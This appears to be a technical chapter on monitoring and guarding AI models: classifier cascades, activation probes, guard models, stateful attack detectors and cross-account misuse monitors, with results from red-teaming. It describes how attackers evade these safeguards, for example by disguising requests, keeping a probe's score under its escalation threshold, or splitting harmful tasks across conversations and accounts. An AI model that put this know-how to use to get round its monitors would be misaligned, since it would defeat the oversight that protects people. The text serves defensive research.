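The 2025 system had an input classifier that screened the prompt and an output classifier that screened the reply. After every token of the reply, the output classifier gave a score estimating whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system cut the reply off once the score passed a threshold. This let users see the reply as the model wrote it.

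Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for normal use. A more practical version, which blocked information on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test on attacks left out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. This version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they provide little evidence about how well the more practical version would resist such attacks.

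### Judging the reply together with the prompt

A year later, Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tested the older design further and found that attackers could get past it by disguising the request, the reply or both. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not detect when harmless-looking words in the reply stood for something dangerous.

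Disguising answers can make them less accurate, because the model has to do extra work to produce the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% with two of the disguises. A defence that forces attackers to use disguises can therefore make the answers they obtain less reliable. But the large difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

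The successor uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues did no special training for this. They gave the reply as well as the prompt to their existing input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. This used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

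### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one, an arrangement called a *cascade*. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes on only the exchanges that look suspicious, which were about 10% of the total. The larger one then decides whether to block them.

The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one. If the larger one costs 1 unit, the average cost of the cascade is

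$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

so most of the spending goes on the first stage. In practice the total cost was 5.4 times lower than that of the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software.

The smaller classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because its flags alone don't block anything. If it flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the larger classifier flags 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. If the smaller classifier flags 98% of attacks and the larger one flags 95% of those, the system blocks about 93% of attacks.

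An attack that the smaller classifier misses never reaches the larger one. Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This protects against attacks like those they had collected, but a new kind of attack might only have to fool the smaller, weaker classifier.

### Linear probes and the sliding window

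Each classifier in that cascade is a separate language model that has to process the whole conversation. The guarded model has already computed activations for every token, and a probe can reuse them. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant. The probe computes a score and converts it into a probability of harm:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

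The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes 95%. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe gives a verdict at every token, so a single odd word could cut off a harmless reply. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

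$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose fifteen ordinary tokens score −4 and one chemical name scores 8. On its own, the name would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score across all sixteen tokens is −3.25, which gives about 4%. A dangerous passage in which all sixteen tokens score 3 still gives 95%. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number instead of sixteen.

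A second change prevents a different mistake. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to judge a conversation before it ends. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one of them later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, since half the examples that begin this way carry a "harmful" label. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at each token by a weight

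$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, as in the paper's experiments, a token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation scores low and hardly counts, so the probe can learn to call it harmless. If the probe gives a token in a harmless conversation a high score, that token counts heavily and training lowers its score.

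Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a separate classifier. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. However, the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had designed to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

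The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If an attacker's wording lowers the classifier's score to −2 but leaves the probe's at 4, the combined score is still 1.3. The attacker could instead get past both by keeping the probe's score below its escalation threshold.

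### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The older design in the table is their own version of the 2025 system.

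| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

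Four of the jailbreaks against the older design got answers to all eight questions, and red-teamers reported needing 27 hours on average to find them. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found no such jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, which took 30 hours.

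The large cost saving is easy to believe, but the evidence for better security is thinner because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the older design and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference between the final system's one vulnerability and the cascade's five is not statistically significant. Taken together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large between them and the older design would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent and ignores changes in the questions and rewards between tests. Dividing by the number of queries also makes a system look safer if its attackers send many queries that have no chance of working.

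Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak of the two-stage cascade produced answers to all the questions. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore shows only how hard the cascade was for the participants to break, and a more capable attacker could still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute has also attacked deployed classifiers successfully, as the next section describes.

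The new architecture explains little of the reduction in refusals. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial, compared with the 0.38% reported for the first generation. But the rebuilt older design flagged only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% is still one query in 2,000, which can mean many alerts for human reviewers.

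Anthropic designed the classifiers, set the test questions and ran the bounty programme. It acknowledges red-teaming by outside organisations, but the published figures are its own. They also cover only one domain, in which harmful requests are rare and fairly distinct from everyday ones, so screening for other harms may be much harder.

### Inputs far longer than the training examples

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to detect because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect cyberattack requests. Google DeepMind trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The tests included harmful requests placed in or around large amounts of harmless code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

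A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt fails on long prompts because, as with perplexity, a large amount of ordinary text hides a short harmful passage.

One remedy is to average scores over short stretches of the prompt and keep the highest average, but a long prompt has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 independent stretches had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless prompt would trigger an alarm about 59% of the time. Anthropic's sliding window involves the same trade-off, since a very short window reacts to single words and a very long one hides short passages.

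The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected learns which tokens to weight more heavily within windows of ten tokens. An attention probe also learns weights but applies them across the whole prompt. The last row of the table is for a language model instructed to classify each prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Automated red-teaming prompts missed |
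|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe and the attention probe looked adequate on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. An attention probe also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train. The selected probe came close to this without training on any long prompts, because a better way of combining the scores made up for most of the missing training data.

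The selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised requests in the last column, about five times its rate for plain attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten short attacks to hide their purpose, and another check confirmed that the replies to them were harmful. The probe missed only 2.4% of short attacks modified with published jailbreaks, which were also absent from training but seem to have made the attacks easier to spot. Testing only on published jailbreaks would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the probe missed disguised requests.

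Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade. Inputs with very high or very low probe scores are classified by the probe alone, and a language model handles the cases in between. Calling Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, the probe can flag an input without confirmation from a second model.

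The results helped Google deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their study covers only prompts, so it can't show whether judging prompts and replies together would catch more of the disguised requests.

### Guard models on prompts from unfamiliar sources

The usual way to test a classifier is to split each collection of prompts into training and test sets, so every source appears in both. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares this with holding a whole collection out of training and testing on it. The experiment used linear probes on four open language models and 18 collections, some of attacks and some of harmless prompts.

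With the usual split, the area under the ROC curve was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than when the probes were tested on a collection they had not trained on. The accuracy gap ranged from 1 to 25 points across collections. Much of the gap arose because the probes learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. If a collection contains only attacks and all its prompts share a format, that format predicts the label perfectly within the collection but is useless elsewhere. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that a classifier identified a prompt's collection from the activations 96.6% of the time. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most for detecting attacks were shortcuts of this kind.

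Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested publicly downloadable guard models from companies including Alibaba, Google, IBM and Meta. These are complete language models that label a prompt as safe or unsafe. He used about 1,300 prompts from public collections and wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research.

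The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Young reports a drop for every model, but the two sets are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that approves almost everything will score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at detecting attacks in both.

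The last column of the table corrects for this. It shows what each model would have scored on the new prompts if it had classified harmful and harmless prompts as accurately as it did over the whole test.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Expected on new prompts from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 83% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 79% |
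| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 78% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

The three strongest models really did get much worse, but the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop for the other two. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their performance falls, and by that measure Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is the best of the group. But its small drop is a weak reason to choose it, because it detected only about half the harmful prompts in the whole test and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on the new prompts was also hardly better than that of the larger model in the same family.

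Young suggests that the stronger models may have been trained on some of the public prompts, though he can't confirm this. The new prompts may also be harder, since he wrote them in styles he expected to work. There are 145 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Some requests that sound like normal business may also be harmless in context, so a guard that allows them isn't necessarily wrong. Even so, these factors are unlikely to account for a fall of 57 points.

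Two of the guard models also sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% of responses for one model and 11.1% for the other. Users normally don't see a guard's output, so this doesn't necessarily leak anything. But it leaves the system without a valid verdict, and a badly designed system might treat that as approval. A linear probe can't fail this way because it only outputs a number.

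### Rules that combine simpler signals

A guard trained on a broad category like hate speech may learn to flag the topic itself, including harmless discussion of ethnic groups. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, try to avoid this by breaking harmful behaviour into smaller parts. They call these parts "cognitive elements", and examples include making a threat, discussing tax and asking somebody to click on a link. A small neural network reads the guarded model's activations and estimates which of 23 elements are present. Written rules then combine them. The rule for a fake tax authority, for instance, is

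$$\text{threat} \;\wedge\; \text{taxation}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". In the experiments, the two elements usually only had to appear somewhere in the same conversation. A conversation that contains only ordinary tax advice doesn't trigger the rule. If a new scam uses elements that the network already recognises, the defender can write another rule without any retraining. The rule also tells a reviewer why the system raised the alarm.

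Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the network on 300 short examples of each element, most of which did not combine elements. They tested it on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing and romance scams. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse. GAVEL had a larger advantage in false alarms, flagging almost none of the harmless conversations on closely related topics, while the classifier flagged about 7%.

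These results cover misuse that the defenders had planned for. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the test conversations may resemble the training examples more than real traffic would. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of one outside collection of ordinary conversations and 0.8% of another. At the higher rate, it would be unusable as an automatic block on a busy chat service.

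Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested GAVEL on other researchers' benchmarks, after an automated tool had written new elements and rules to suit each one. GAVEL detected 97% of harmful examples in a benchmark on political risk and an average of 94.5% in one on hate speech. These results show that GAVEL can be adapted quickly once somebody has described a new harm, but they do not show that it can detect harms nobody has described.

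A test on other languages is better evidence of performance on unseen inputs, because all the training examples were in English. Across four kinds of misuse, GAVEL detected an average of 93% of the harmful conversations in English, 96% in Spanish and 92% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 2%. The elements therefore seem to depend more on meaning than on particular words. In another test, Rozenfeld and colleagues disguised the text of harmful conversations. GPT-4, given the text and instructions on what to look for, detected only 12% of them in one category, while GAVEL detected more than 85% in every category.

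None of these disguises targeted the elements themselves. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that hiding an element would usually spoil the attack, because a scam that depends on threats has to make them, but they leave testing this to future work. If a rule joins elements with "and", an attacker can avoid an alarm by removing any one of them. The rule above would also miss a tax scam that promised a refund instead of threatening a fine, so somebody would have to write another rule to catch it.

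## Detecting attacks across many queries and accounts

An attacker who can only query a model usually has to send many small variations of one input. Each query can look harmless, but these queries resemble one another far more than ordinary queries do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in attacks on an image classifier were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

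The search itself produces this similarity, whatever kind of input the attacker is looking for. A detector that checks for repetition can therefore catch an attack without having seen examples of it, possibly before the attacker finds an input that works.

### Stateful detection step by step

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind for CIFAR-10 images. It handles each query as follows:

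1. A small neural network, the encoder $E$, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy.
2. The system stores the list under the user's account.
3. It finds the 50 earlier lists from that account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the system bans the account and clears its history.

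For a new query $q$ with nearest earlier queries $q_1, \dots, q_{50}$, the average is

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \|E(q) - E(q_i)\|_2$$

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order. They then ran two standard attacks, followed by versions that disguised the queries to evade the detector. The last column shows the average number of accounts an attacker would lose before finding one adversarial input.

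| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary following | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary following, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |

In the first two rows, the attacker sent about 51 queries per banned account. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught nearly every account as soon as it could. The attacks still succeeded. The detector only makes an attack harder, and only if new accounts are hard to open, for example because each requires a valid credit card or phone number.

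The encoder accounts for many of those lost accounts. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with plain distance between pixels, the best disguised attack lost 12 accounts instead of 97. An attacker could also use one account and wait for old queries to expire. If the system keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting out 97 detections takes more than a year.

### Comparing queries from every account

Blacklight removes the advantage of opening new accounts by comparing each query with earlier queries from everybody. To do this quickly, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

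1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It moves a window of 20 values along the image and computes a hash at each position. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same content. A CIFAR-10 image produces 3,053 of them.
3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of any earlier query, it refuses to answer.

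If an attacker alters one value enough to change how it rounds, 20 of the 3,053 hashes change, so on average the fingerprint loses less than one of its 50 hashes. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs normally share very few hashes.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attack methods on four image datasets. It detected every attack and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It detected four of the methods after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the fifth after 19 to 48. The table compares Blacklight with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10, assuming that the attacker continues from a new account after each ban.

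| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 1.0–1.8% | 68.8–99.6% |
| Average queries before the first flag | 52–54 | 2–28 |
| Attacks that still succeeded | 78–100% | 0% |

The gap in the first row comes mostly from the earlier detector's rules. That detector clears its history after each detection and then needs 50 more queries, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. The last row is more important because it shows that Blacklight refuses so many queries that no attacker finished within 100,000 attempts.

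### Adaptive attackers and harmless repetition

Despite these results, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that adaptive attackers, who plan for the defence, could defeat such systems. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) likewise notes that known attacks get past Blacklight.

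Part of the problem, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), is that these detectors compare the new query with one earlier query at a time. They can miss an attack if no two of its queries are similar enough, and raise a false alarm when two harmless queries happen to match. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors, so choosing a better threshold can improve detection only to a limited extent. Some harmless traffic, such as stills from a security camera, is also so repetitive that it may look just like a series of attack queries.

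Another approach counts how many of an account's queries fall close to the classifier's decision boundary, regardless of their similarity. Adversarial inputs tend to lie near this boundary, where a small change would alter the answer. But an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success, so the alarm may come late.

### Counting flags on language-model accounts

Similarity is harder to measure in text because two versions of the same request may share few words. A provider can instead count how often its guard classifier flags each account.

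Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries. A user who sends 1,000 of them will get 0.5 false flags on average and, if the mistakes are independent, has about a one in 6,000 chance of getting five or more. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with only 5% flagged will get about 50 flags. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because a chemist will trigger many more false flags than a novelist. A high count is therefore a reason to review the account, not proof of an attack.

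In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its automated attack beat leading deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. AISI therefore argues for monitoring traffic in batches. The accounts it used were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned.

### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

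Counting flagged requests doesn't help if no single request looks harmful. In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, gets help with each and combines the answers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers aimed at thirty targets and gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

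*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such splitting helps an attacker. It uses questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models get wrong. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates qualified, including 50 on biology. Asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered only 3.0% of the biology questions and GPT-5 only 1.3%, mainly because they refused. When a weak model split up the questions and combined the answers, the figures rose to 46.0% and 50.6%. The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers are probably guesses.

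They then tried to detect the split-up questions. The simplest detector judged each prompt alone. To judge a user's prompts together, they first considered looking at the most recent ones, but an attacker can push suspicious prompts out of view by sending harmless ones. Their *stateful buffer* instead keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and a language model judges them together.

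Suppose 20 of a user's 400 queries belong to a harmful task and are spread evenly. The last 100 queries contain only five of them, but the buffer could hold all 20 if the first classifier scores them as more suspicious than most of the harmless queries.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, one prompt at a time | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard trained on these attacks, one prompt at a time | 0.76 |
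| The same trained model, with the buffer | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, with the buffer | 0.86 |

The buffer helped the larger model much more, raising its score from 0.71 to 0.86. But even the best detector was far from reliable, and attackers could still raise the false positive rate by adding harmless queries. The defender also had an advantage in the second and third rows, because it could train on a fifth of the prompts.

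### Monitoring a conversation as it develops

A *sequential monitor* rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including the prompts from a 2025 study of sequential monitors. It used simulated conversations with AI agents, which act through tools such as email. Some users split up a harmful task, and some tools returned prompt injections.

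They also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carried out the attacker's goal. The table shows four monitors that all used the same language model.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up tasks, area under ROC | Prompt injection, area under ROC | Split-up tasks with a well-timed first flag |
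|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% |
| The combined intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Relevant quotations picked out by another model call | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |

The monitor in the second row was the best at detecting split-up tasks but close to chance on prompt injection, an unfamiliar attack for a monitor designed around what users ask for. Asking about the agent's action instead fixed this almost completely. Whether an action is harmful doesn't depend on who asked for it, so this approach seems more likely to work on other unfamiliar attacks.

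Most mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. A defender may not mind an early flag if the conversation later turns harmful, and accepting flags up to four messages early raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. False alarms are a bigger problem, because Pramod and colleagues allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, a rate that would be unworkable on a busy public service.

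### Adding up what a user has obtained

An attacker can also send each part of a task in a new conversation. In *Magnet: Detecting Cross-Session AI Misuse* (unrelated to the image detector MagNet), Isak and Dressman (2026) compared three ways of sending the same parts to nine models. The average success rate was 18.7% when they sent all the parts in one message, 26% across several messages in one conversation and 37.4% across separate conversations. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

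Their proposed detector ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack, such as a form that captures passwords and code that sends email. For each session $s$, the system makes a list $v_s$ with a 1 for each component the user obtained and a 0 for the rest. It then updates the user's inventory $I_u$:

$$I_u \leftarrow I_u \vee v_s$$

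The symbol $\vee$ means "or", so a component stays in the inventory once the user has obtained it, and harmless queries can't dilute the record as they could an average. If an attack has five components and the threshold is 60%, the system flags the user when they obtain the third, even if hundreds of harmless sessions came in between.

The inventory never shrinks, which is a drawback for honest users who gradually collect the components of an attack. A web developer, for example, may well build a password form and an email tool over several years. The system also covers only attacks that come from a single account and whose components somebody has listed.

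### Linking activity from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dropped that last assumption. They built an automated attacker that split cybersecurity tasks across separate accounts without revealing the overall aim in any one of them. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every task split within a single conversation but only 20% of those split across accounts.

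Their own monitor first gives each request a suspicion score and converts it into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then groups the request with similar ones from other users. To find the right group, it compares the request with a summary of each group, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If a request is suspicious, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

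This monitor caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, with negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues improved it after two months of red-teaming by people with full access to it. They found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants across accounts. The same kind of repetition reveals attacks on image classifiers.

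The main doubt is whether the monitor's advantage would hold at the scale of a real service. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service may have vastly more harmless conversations for each harmful one than the 10 or 100 in the simulated traffic.

### Attacks that leave little or no trail

All these methods rely on the attacker sending a series of queries to the defender, but a transfer attack is prepared on another model and may not require one. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining stateful detection with adversarial training on attacks developed against other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one such transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

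Attacks that need fewer queries are also harder to detect. When Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attacks that needed only 10 queries, Blacklight caught at least 91% of attacks by three of the five methods, but only 48% and 31% of attacks by the other two. An attacker who doesn't care which image the model gets wrong needs no search, because a classifier with 92% accuracy will misclassify about one ordinary image in 13.

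*AdvQDet* (2024) points out that attackers can get around per-account records by opening many accounts. OWASP recommends limiting total use as well as each user's use, which slows down attackers who work together but can also slow down everyone else. If attackers run a model on their own hardware, the developer has no queries to monitor. They can experiment on that model without limit, or use it to split up tasks for a better-guarded model.

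Keeping records also raises privacy concerns. The image detectors can store encodings or one-way hashes instead of the pictures, and Blacklight can delete its fingerprints every day. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who waited for each daily reset would still need about three years with the fastest method tested. Language-model monitors are more intrusive because another model, and sometimes a person, has to read what users wrote. Pramod and colleagues call such a monitor a surveillance mechanism. Keeping conversations longer improves a provider's chance of catching a slow attack, but OWASP notes that privacy law may limit how long it can keep them.

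## Confidence thresholds and refusing to decide

Abstention means withholding an answer when the model's confidence score is too low. It requires no record of earlier queries, and it can stop an unseen attack if the attack produces a low score.

### The softmax score and Chow's rule

A classifier first gives every class $k$ a raw score $f_k$. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

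$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The usual confidence score is the largest predicted class probability $p_k$. For example, a road-sign classifier with three classes (stop sign, speed limit and anything else) might abstain when its confidence is below 0.9.

| Input | Raw scores | Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 4, 1, 0 | Stop | 0.94 | Accepted |
| Stop sign, weak attack | 2, 3, 0 | Speed limit | 0.71 | Sent to the fallback |
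| Stop sign, stronger attack | 1, 6, 0 | Speed limit | 0.99 | Accepted |

The threshold raises an alert for an attack that only just changes the model's answer, but not for the stronger attack, because the model is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right answer on the clean sign.

Two numbers describe how a threshold performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. In a CIFAR-10 example from Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, a network that decides every case is wrong about 5% of the time. Deciding only the 80% of cases with the highest confidence lowers its selective risk to about 0.5%. The other 20% of cases include nearly all those the network would get wrong, but it would classify more than three quarters of that 20% correctly.

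The best threshold depends on costs. A rule that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s compares the expected cost of deciding with the cost of abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the system should decide when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}} < C_{\text{abstain}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{abstain}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a wrong answer costs £100 and a review costs £10, the threshold is 0.9. If a review costs only £1, the threshold rises to 0.99.

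Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the softmax score only estimates it. For the strongly attacked stop sign, the score makes the expected cost of deciding appear to be about £1, so the system decides. Its answer is certainly wrong, so the real cost is £100.

### Calibration on ordinary data

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Many networks are overconfident even on ordinary inputs. Developers often correct this by dividing the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax.

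At a temperature of 2, the model's confidence falls to 0.74 on the clean stop sign and 0.88 on the strongly attacked one. No temperature can reverse this order, because the winning class leads the other two classes by 5 and 6 points on the attacked sign but only 3 and 4 on the clean one. Any threshold that rejects the attacked sign therefore also rejects the clean one.

Calibration is also an average over inputs from one source. If a system gives 1,000 ordinary images a confidence of 0.99 and classifies 990 of them correctly, its score is perfectly calibrated on those images. But an attacker can look for inputs like the other ten and send only those, so that every answer is wrong at a confidence of 0.99. How often this will happen can't be estimated from the calibration data, because the attacker chooses inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

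### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, for a very common type of network, confidence usually rises as inputs become less like the training data.

The ReLU function, used inside these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from it divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many. From then on each raw score changes at a constant rate, and the score that rises fastest eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

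For example, suppose there are two classes, with scores of $2a$ and $1.5a$ in that last region, where $a$ is the number multiplying the input. At $a = 10$ the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. At $a = 20$ the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. By the theorem, the confidence approaches 1 as $a$ grows for almost every starting input, unless two classes have exactly the same rates in that region.

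Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on real networks. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of about 8. They then moved the pixels back into the permitted range, and the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images.

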